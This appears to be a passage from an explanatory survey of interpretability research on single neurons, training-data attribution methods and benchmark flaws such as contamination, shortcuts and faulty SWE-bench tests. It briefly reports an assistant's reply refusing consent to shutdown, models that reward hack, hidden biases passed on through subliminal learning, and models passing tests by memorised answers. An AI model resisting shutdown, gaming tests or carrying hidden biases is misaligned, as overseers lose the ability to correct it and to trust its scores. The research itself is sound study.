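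The hand-picking makes the circuit look tidier than it is, and the researchers also chose how strongly to steer each group. A test of one neuron on all 50 questions of this kind is more convincing. The researchers multiplied the activation of the highest-ranked "say a capital" neuron by amounts from 0 to 2. For most questions, at least one of these amounts changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So one neuron can control one step of an answer, here the step from a state to its capital.

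Not every neuron is this influential. The six neurons behind "an" each have little effect on their own, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

### Are neural networks already clean?

Arora and colleagues showed that small sets of neurons can be useful. Cammarata goes much further, arguing that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are and that the field misread its best-known evidence against this. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

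Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image model in which the problem first appeared. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata trained a version with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Superposition predicts that they would each combine more unrelated things. This is a good test because the two theories predict different results, but it relies on Cammarata's own judgement of which neurons are interpretable.

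For language models, he tentatively estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small offshoots. Roughly another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent muddle to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two unrelated triggers, but its training history shows that one is an extension of the other.

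Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For every token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons of the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

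They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct ways the neuron takes part in the computation. Most neurons had one mode that accounted for all or nearly all of their effect. Some also had a rare extra mode. For example, a Colorado neuron had an occasional tornado mode.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested them in several ways:

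- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description. Using the simulated values in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.
- From the descriptions, the agents wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

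The last result is the most impressive, because a description that only summarised the collected examples would be unlikely to do better than them. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, partly because random text is an easy comparison. Almost any description of a Colorado neuron will separate a passage about Denver from a recipe, but a passage about Utah would be harder. Strong firing is also rare, so most of the passages the judge flags could be false positives. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when it does and when it doesn't, the judge will flag about 51 passages per thousand, and about 50 of those will be wrong.

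Both works come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Its research pages, including *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), link to a product named Silico, prices and demonstrations. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore gains if people believe that networks are easy to interpret. But Arora and colleagues, from the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, and Shone and Dunlap, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also found neurons more useful than their reputation suggested.

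### What the figures depend on

Cammarata's 90% is not directly comparable to the 1.7% from 2023. The 2023 figure came from an automated measure applied to an older model, while Cammarata's figure counts jobs, which requires someone to decide what a single job is. He acknowledges that the number changes with this decision and with how many weak activations he counts. A neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which could be one loosely defined job or several related ones. He argues that why things share a neuron matters more than how many there are. This is reasonable, since a neuron for ships and steam engines is much less of a problem than one for an arbitrary mixture, but it makes the claim harder to test with a single percentage.

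Ignoring weak activations makes neurons look simpler. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in roughly the top or bottom 3% of their range, and that these activations are also the easiest to describe. Even so, the 2.9% rise in loss is not negligible. By the re-fitted Chinchilla law, cutting a model like Chinchilla from 70 billion parameters to 15 billion, with the same training data, would raise its loss by about the same amount. This is only a rough comparison between very different models, but it suggests that the weak activations together contribute a fair amount to the model's performance.

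The 7.8% figure also leaves out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues didn't prune. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to their work, included it and found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule. If all the neurons are ranked together instead of layer by layer, 12% are enough for the same rise in loss.

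The reply then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

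Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to understand one predicted word, even if each neuron is clear. A circuit for a particular behaviour, such as subject–verb agreement, can be far smaller, but Arora and colleagues admit that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

In mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, so they may look selective partly because the router has already sorted the text. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

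The choice of text could matter even more. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for behaviour nobody expected, so descriptions should be tested on unusual inputs. The post suggests gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens that disrupt a model, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. A neuron described from ordinary text may behave differently on these inputs. Researchers had already seen neurons' apparent meanings change from one dataset to another in BERT, an older language model.

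### Where the compression might be

Shone and Dunlap counted the concepts a neuron contributes to the output, rather than the kinds of text that activate it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. By this measure, the "John" neuron is simple, although the kinds of text that activate it look unrelated.

The result doesn't rule out that a neuron contributes one concept in one context and a different one in another, without ever contributing both at once. This context-dependence is part of what Turner and colleagues describe. Shone and Dunlap also read the neurons' vectors with the Jacobian lens, so they could not detect anything the lens misses. But they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, so the meaning of its vector is not specific to the next layer.

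The model still has to compress somewhere, because the residual stream of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions and 442,368 neurons write to it. At most 4,096 directions in the stream can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' vectors must overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that in a well-trained model near its full capacity, something like superposition happens in the stream but not in the neurons, because using it in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than superposition saved. Linsefors also points to VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

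The toy model is compatible with this, because its compressed layer $h$ has no nonlinear function and so resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. However, Elhage and colleagues found that at least some kinds of computation can take place in superposition, so the toy models don't rule out superposition in the neurons. Linsefors's argument is about efficiency, and a network doesn't have to be efficient in every layer.

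A model without packed neurons would still need a way to store more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest how this could work. The neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, and one neuron can help recall many facts, as the "John" neuron does for facts about a hacker's tool and a Gospel. A few hundred thousand neurons can combine in far more ways than there are facts to store. On this account, a single neuron usually explains one part of an answer, and the fact depends on which neurons are active together.

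Single neurons can be useful even without a complete account of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by looking at the text that activates them most strongly, their descriptions and the words they promote, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, the neurons changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Finding a suitable neuron takes no labelled data or further training, so it is worth trying first, but labelled examples are still worth collecting when detection has to be reliable.

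## Which training data produced a behaviour?

Switching off a neuron or removing a direction can show what a finished model relies on, but not which training texts led it to do so. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without a certain text and see what changes. Kandpal and colleagues did this for a large group of documents at once. Testing every document separately would take one training run each, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result.

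### Influence functions

The classic estimate comes from statistics. Suppose training has found weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples, $J(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. At the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$, the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

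Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the data holds the weights in place and $z$ can't move them far. For the loss on a query $q$, such as a test question, the chain rule then gives the influence function:

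$$\frac{dL(q)}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

Each example has a weight of $1/N$ in the average, so deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/N$.

Suppose a model with a single parameter is fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the squared loss $(\theta-x)^2$. The best fit is their mean, 3. The gradient of the loss on 6 is $2(3-6)=-6$ and the Hessian is 2, so $d\theta/d\epsilon=3$. Deleting 6 corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/3$, which moves the estimated best fit from 3 to 2. Refitting without 6 gives exactly 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

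The two differ because deleting an example also removes its share of the curvature. At $\theta=3$, the slope of the remaining loss is 2. The influence function divides this by the curvature of all three examples, which is also 2, giving a move of 1. But the two remaining examples have a curvature of only $4/3$, which gives a move of 1.5. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev et al., 2023) starts from an older formula for logistic regression that corrects for this by dividing by one minus the example's share of the curvature. Here the share is one third, and $1/(1-\tfrac13)=1.5$. For a mean of a million numbers, the correction hardly matters when one number is removed, but when half are removed, the uncorrected estimate is only half the true change.

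The estimate for the query's loss can be further off. If the query is the number 2, its true loss falls from 1 to 0.25. The influence function extends the slope of the loss in a straight line and predicts a loss of $-1$, but a squared loss can't be negative.

### Influence in large models

Neural networks break two assumptions of the derivation. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and $H$ may have no inverse because many settings of the weights can give the same function. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) replaces $H$ with a similar matrix that always has an inverse. The formula then estimates the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model, rather than retraining it. The adjustment makes the model fit $z$ slightly better, with a penalty for changing its weights or its outputs on other data. Grosse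 and colleagues therefore expect their scores to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits.

The matrix is also too big to store. For one layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, it has 16 trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which builds an approximation from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Together these have 17 million entries. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature along each axis of the approximation. With this method, they could study models with up to 52 billion parameters, although they included only the MLP weights and searched only part of the training data, at least 10 million sequences in most experiments.

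One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but were about other things. In the largest model studied, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer asks the crew to stay. The reply came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, but the influence scores are for smaller models without fine-tuning, so they suggest where a model could have picked up such a reply, not why the assistant gave it.

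For most queries, no single text had much influence. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues plotted eight queries for the largest model, and no sequence had an influence of 1 on any of them. An influence of 1 would mean that one more copy of the sequence multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. The method can detect memorisation. For famous passages such as the Gettysburg Address, the most influential sequences always contained the exact words.

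Word order mattered more than expected. Training texts had a substantial influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" only if they mentioned the office before the name. This may help explain why models struggle with reversed questions. For example, a document stating that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk would do little to help a model answer a question that names the club and asks for the band.

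### Following the run, retraining and searching the text

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by following the training run itself. A gradient step on example $z$ with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, and so lowers the loss on $q$ by about $\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$. Their method, TracIn, adds this up over saved checkpoints $\theta_t$:

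$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

If a corpus contains the same article twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, so both would seem unimportant. TracIn instead credits each copy with how much it reduced the loss when the model trained on it.

Pruthi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and ranked every image by its influence on the model's loss on that same image. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for each of the two rival methods. Such a ranking is useful for cleaning data, but the experiment tests whether the scores pick out unusual examples, not whether they predict the effect of retraining.

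TracIn also leaves out how one training step affects later steps. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that TracIn's ideal form assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which would be far too slow in practice. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) adds that examples with unusually large gradients get overly high scores.

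Datamodels, which Ilyas et al. introduced in 2022, rely on retraining. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that uses the presence or absence of each training example to predict the output on the query. Each example's coefficient is its influence. Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, gets similar scores with less computation. It approximates the trained network by a linear model, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages the results over a few trained networks.

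Park and colleagues compare methods using the linear datamodeling score. They train models on random subsets of the data and measure how well each method predicts the order of the models' outputs, with 1 for a perfect match. By this measure, TRAK could match datamodels on an image classifier and a small language model while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

All these methods add up scores for single examples, and a sum cannot capture every way that examples depend on each other. If either of two copies of an example is enough to teach the model a fact, removing one copy has no effect but removing both has the full effect. No pair of fixed scores can give both results.

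OLMoTrace searches a model's training data for wording that also appears in its output. Barez and colleagues explain that it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 comparisons. OLMoTrace reports the longest matching stretches, such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" in a short biography of Celine Dion. Such searches can also find test questions in the training data, a problem known as contamination. But a match doesn't show that the model would have answered differently if those words had been missing from its training data.

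| Method | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | A gradient for every training example searched | Events that reorganise the network during training |
| TracIn | Saved checkpoints, and a gradient for every example at each | An example's effect on later training steps |
| Datamodels | Tens of thousands of training runs, or more | Effects that do not add up, as with copies |
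| TRAK | A few training runs, and a gradient for every example in each | The same, and whatever its linear approximation leaves out |
| OLMoTrace | An index of the whole corpus | Paraphrase, translation and any influence without shared wording |

### This model or a new one?

"What would happen without this document?" can mean how models would behave on average if someone removed the document, reshuffled the data and trained again, or how this particular model would have turned out if its own run had left the document out. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two. The answers can differ because data from late in training has more influence, so a document that happened to come up near the end may matter a lot to one model but much less on average over all possible orders.

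A company choosing data for its next model needs the first answer, while someone investigating an error in a deployed model needs the second. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why methods built for the first question have trouble with the second. If $f$ is the output of a newly trained model and $\hat f$ is a prediction made from the data alone, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}f\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}f)^2\big].$$

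The second term comes from the random starting weights and data order, and no choice of $\hat f$ can reduce it. If the researcher fixes both, the term becomes zero and accurate prediction becomes possible.

MAGIC treats the whole training run as one long calculation. It starts with a weight $w_i$ on each training example and ends with the query's loss $f$. The method works backwards from the last training step to the first, adding up how a small change in each $w_i$ would have affected $f$ through that step. It needs the model's state at every step, so it saves some checkpoints and reruns the steps between them. The predicted effect of deleting a set of examples $S$ is then

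$$\Delta(S)\approx-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by deleting a random 1% of the data and repeating the training run. For an image classifier, the correlation between MAGIC's predicted losses and the actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. The comparison disadvantages TRAK, which averages over several training runs and so suits the other question better. MAGIC became less accurate as they deleted more data, because its formula is still a straight-line approximation.

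The method also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard procedures don't. A simple fix is to treat the first few hundred steps as part of the starting point, but then the method cannot assess the data used in those steps.

Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. This is manageable in fine-tuning, where datasets can be small, such as the sets of insecure code examples that can make a model broadly harmful, and when there is only one number to explain. For example, *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to calculate how each recorded trajectory in a robot's training data affects a single measure of the robot's performance.

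*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) estimates scores for many queries using fewer backward passes than queries. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of queries, so the method measures a few combinations and estimates each query's scores from the results. This saves a lot of computation but loses much of the accuracy. For 500 queries to a language model with 92 million parameters, 500 separate passes gave a linear datamodeling score of 0.995. The paper's best method for this purpose scored 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50, though each of those passes also needs a forward pass through training.

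### Frequent facts and rare, clustered ones

Most of an answer's support is spread over many texts, so the overall make-up of the data can explain more than any one document. The simplest property of the data is how often a fact appears. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of relevant documents.

The gradients suggest why each additional document stating the same fact has less effect. Such documents push the weights in similar directions, so their effects accumulate, but the pushes get smaller as the model's predictions improve. If the model gives the right word a probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that word's score has size $1-p$, which is close to 1 when $p$ is near 0 and only 0.1 when $p=0.9$.

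Counts don't measure how varied the examples are, and repeating a sentence raises the count without adding variety. Biderman and colleagues cite several studies in which models could systematically combine concepts only if the concepts had appeared in diverse contexts during training. They also cite Qin et al., who found that the syntactic complexity of the training sentences determines whether a model learns a grammatical rule or a superficial shortcut.

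The arrangement of the training data can determine whether a model learns from context. In 2022, Chan et al. trained transformers on sequences of labelled images. The models learned to rely more on labels given earlier in the sequence than on labels stored in their weights when the same items came up in clusters and when there were many rare classes. One model could use both context and stored labels well if a few classes were common and many were rare, as with words in natural language. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn from context even with such data.

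If a rare surname appears 200 times in one novel and nowhere else, a model can't have memorized it before reading that novel, but it can use the first mention to help predict the other 199. Training therefore favours copying from the context when rare items come in clusters, and memory when items are common and have fixed meanings.

The preference for context may not last, since in some artificial settings models later rely on stored answers instead. Chan et al. also used artificial sequences, so their results don't show what plays the same role in ordinary training text.

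### Tracing a mechanism to its training data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* looks for the texts that form a particular component, mainly induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. It changes the influence function in two ways. A score $f$ for how well the component does its job replaces the loss on a query, and the gradients cover only the component's own weights $u$:

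$$\text{influence of }z\text{ on the component}=-\nabla_u f^{\top}H_u^{-1}\nabla_u L(z).$$

For an induction head, $f$ measures how much the head raises the score of the correct next token when a random block of tokens repeats. The researchers studied Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and calculated the influence of every training example used while the heads form. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half the total influence. Many of these were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". This fits the results of Chan et al., because a model can predict a meaningless string only by copying it from the context.

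They then repeated the training, either ignoring the gradients of the most influential examples or adding copies of them. In each case, they changed no more than 10% of the data. Removing the examples delayed or weakened the heads, and adding copies made them form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen examples had almost no effect. These experiments matter because the scores come from the kind of approximation that Grosse and colleagues expected to miss the formation of circuits.

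The selected examples affected only how fast the heads formed. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without them, and kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples in the window. The original timing of the examples also mattered little, since influential examples from well before or after the change sped it up when the researchers moved them into the window. So the abrupt appearance of induction heads doesn't require a sudden supply of special texts. Ordinary data seems to build them up gradually, and repetitive data seems to do so faster.

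In-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads. The researchers call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, though they accept that there may be hidden confounders. For example, repetitive text could also train other components that use the context, and changing only the data cannot separate their contribution from that of the heads. The method also counts only direct effects on a component's own weights, so a text that strengthens the previous-token head, on which the induction head depends, may get too low a score.

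In a practical test, a language model described the patterns in the 2,000 most influential examples for the smallest Pythia model and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this text made induction heads 10–16% stronger by the end of the window in all four sizes of model, with no visible harm to general performance. For the largest of the four, the patterns from the smallest model worked better than its own, raising the score by 10% instead of 3%. This makes experiments on small models, which take less compute, more useful. For models with one and seven billion parameters, the researchers inspected the influential examples but did not retrain.

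### Side effects of changing the data

If developers know which data teaches a model something, they can leave that data out. Barez and colleagues describe *Deep Ignorance*, a project that removed text related to biological hazards from the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. The researchers used topic filters to choose which text to remove. It is still unclear whether influence functions can reliably identify the right text.

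Removing data can also change what a model learns from the rest. Barez and colleagues cite Borkar et al., who found that deleting some people's personal information can make a model memorise more of other people's. Adding one person's information increased how much the model memorised of other people's by about 7.5 times. Whether a model memorises a text depends partly on similar texts elsewhere in the data, so scoring each text separately can miss this effect.

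The most influential examples may also look harmless. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's hidden bias even when the outputs are just sequences of numbers. Neither a person reading the numbers nor a search for matching words would find the bias. Gradient-based methods don't depend on wording, so they could in principle identify the sequences responsible, but someone would still have to work out why those numbers had that effect.

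## How much of a test score is due to the test?

A test score can change without any change to the model, because it is an average over the items that someone chose to include. If a share $p_g$ of the items belongs to group $g$, and the model gets a fraction $a_g$ of that group right, its score is

$$S=\sum_g p_g\,a_g .$$

Suppose model A gets 95% of common cases right and 40% of rare ones. Its score is 89.5% on a test with 90% common cases, but 67.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. The mix can also reverse a ranking, as with a model B that is worse on common cases and better on rare ones:

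| | Common cases | Rare cases | Test with 90% common cases | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Model B | 85% | 70% | 83.5% | 77.5% |

The first test suits a company whose users mostly bring common cases, and the second is better for checking whether a model can handle rare ones.

The number of items also affects how precise a score is. For $n$ items chosen independently, a score $S$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{S(1-S)/n}$. A score of 80% on 100 items has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a three-point gap between two models may be due to chance.

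### Contamination

Researchers who have the training data can check for contamination by searching the data for test items or close copies. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) flags a test item if any 13 consecutive words of it also occur in the corpus, then scores the models again without the flagged items. It flagged fewer than 0.3% of items on nine of the twelve tasks it checked.

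Like OLMoTrace, this search misses paraphrases and translations, and *LeakScale* (2026) cites evidence that these can still inflate scores. Developers also often keep their training data private, so some methods test the model instead. One compares the probability a model gives to the benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it gives to shuffled versions. If the published order is arbitrary and the model never saw it, there is only a 1% chance that the model will give it a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles. Leaked questions can be harder to detect once a model has been trained further after pretraining.

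Contamination late in training can raise scores considerably. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. It averaged 53.3% after fine-tuning on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of all six benchmarks. That was below the 61.2% it reached with 1.2 million clean examples. The copies made no difference on one benchmark, a mathematics competition.

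In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single copy of a test set in the pretraining data can matter. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. For each number of copies, they fitted a scaling law to the loss on the test set. With no copies, the law's constant term, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, was 3.59 nats. Almost all the models trained with one copy got below that, so the fitted law, taken literally, implies that one copy reduced the loss more than unlimited training on clean text would.

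That floor is suspiciously high, though. It would mean that even an infinitely large model typically gave the right token a probability of less than 3%, so extrapolating from such small models probably overstates the floor. With up to 10 copies, the models had lower loss but solved about as few problems as uncontaminated ones. Their scores jumped only at around 100 copies, as happens with other all-or-nothing scoring, where loss falls gradually but the score rises only late.

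A hundred copies would make up about 2% of the largest model's training data, which is a lot for an accidental leak. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold could be lower for commercial models. Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect of the contamination.

Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Either change brought the contaminated models' scores back to almost zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning mathematics they could apply to other problems. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, also exposed memorisation. Going from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A large commercial model would probably lose less from these changes,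 because it can solve many such problems without having seen them.

Writing new questions avoids the need to detect contamination. GSM1K, for example, imitates the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its makers kept it private. If the two tests are equally hard, a model that does much better on GSM8K than on GSM1K has probably trained on GSM8K.

### Shortcuts

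A model can also score well on a test it has never seen, by following a rule that happens to work for most of the items. Geirhos et al. (2020) called this shortcut learning. In an example from *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a classifier that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them fails on a picture of a cow on a beach. Test pictures from the same source as the training set wouldn't reveal this, since most of those cows stand on grass too.

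McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test to detect whether models use a shortcut when deciding if one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but it will then wrongly answer yes if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, 2,158 examples supported this rule and 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut.

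The new test, HANS, contained 30,000 sentence pairs covering this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gave the wrong answer for half of the pairs. On those pairs, four models that did well on MNLI mostly scored below 10%. Guessing would give about 50%, so scores this low suggest that the models were applying the rule.

BERT, one of the models, scored 0% when the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Yet it did well on grammar tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it seems to have had this information but not used it on these pairs. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe, which suggests that the data was a large part of the cause. The architecture contributed too, since a model that received each sentence's grammatical structure did better on some of the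 pairs after training on the same data.

For models that take images, the usual check is to remove the image and ask the question anyway. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that for every model and benchmark combination it tested, accuracy without the image was higher than the accuracy gained by adding it. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) seems to contradict this. Its 14 models scored an average of 16 points above chance from the text alone, compared with about 45 to 55 points above chance with all inputs, so text shortcuts explained less than half of their performance.

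Much of the disagreement between the two measures comes from how they treat guessing. The questions in *Modality Fault Lines* have four options, so a model that scores 16 points above chance from text alone gets about 41% of them right. Pictures and sound add about 29 to 39 points. The text therefore accounts for more of the score than the other media do by the first measure, which includes correct guesses, but for only about a third by the second, which counts only points above chance. The second is the better measure of shortcuts on multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess correctly without using a shortcut.

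A score that stays the same without the image doesn't always indicate a shortcut. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) lists one task as barely affected by removing the images, but all three models scored zero on it even with the images. On another task, where the layout was fixed, one model scored 100% without any images.

### Faulty and saturated tests

Some test questions don't measure what they are meant to measure. *ASTERISM* (2026) examined 32,688 questions that are supposed to require comparing several images. It found that 21.2% could be answered from one image and another 3.0% from the question alone. A further 8.6% were ambiguous, wrongly marked or duplicates.

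SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that the whole industry uses, shows how much such faults can matter. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and its solution counts if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each problem. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

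One reason was faulty marking. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a function called `get_annotation`. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The audit covered only hard problems, so its 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole set, but the 82 faulty problems it found still make up 16% of the 500. A model that relied only on the descriptions could therefore hardly score above 84%, and most of the gap between 80.9% and 100% might be due to the test. Such a test is saturated, meaning that the best models are so close to the highest achievable score that it can no longer separate them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, gives an earlier error estimate of only 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench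 Verified* but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the human solution or the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test, so a small gain near the ceiling may reflect exposure to the answers.

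OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review with AI agents classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a review by engineers classed 34.1% as broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

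If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones could score at most 70%, so some of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Models can pass some of these with incomplete solutions because the tests are too loose. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored history. Epoch AI deletes the later history before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

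### Changing the questions on purpose

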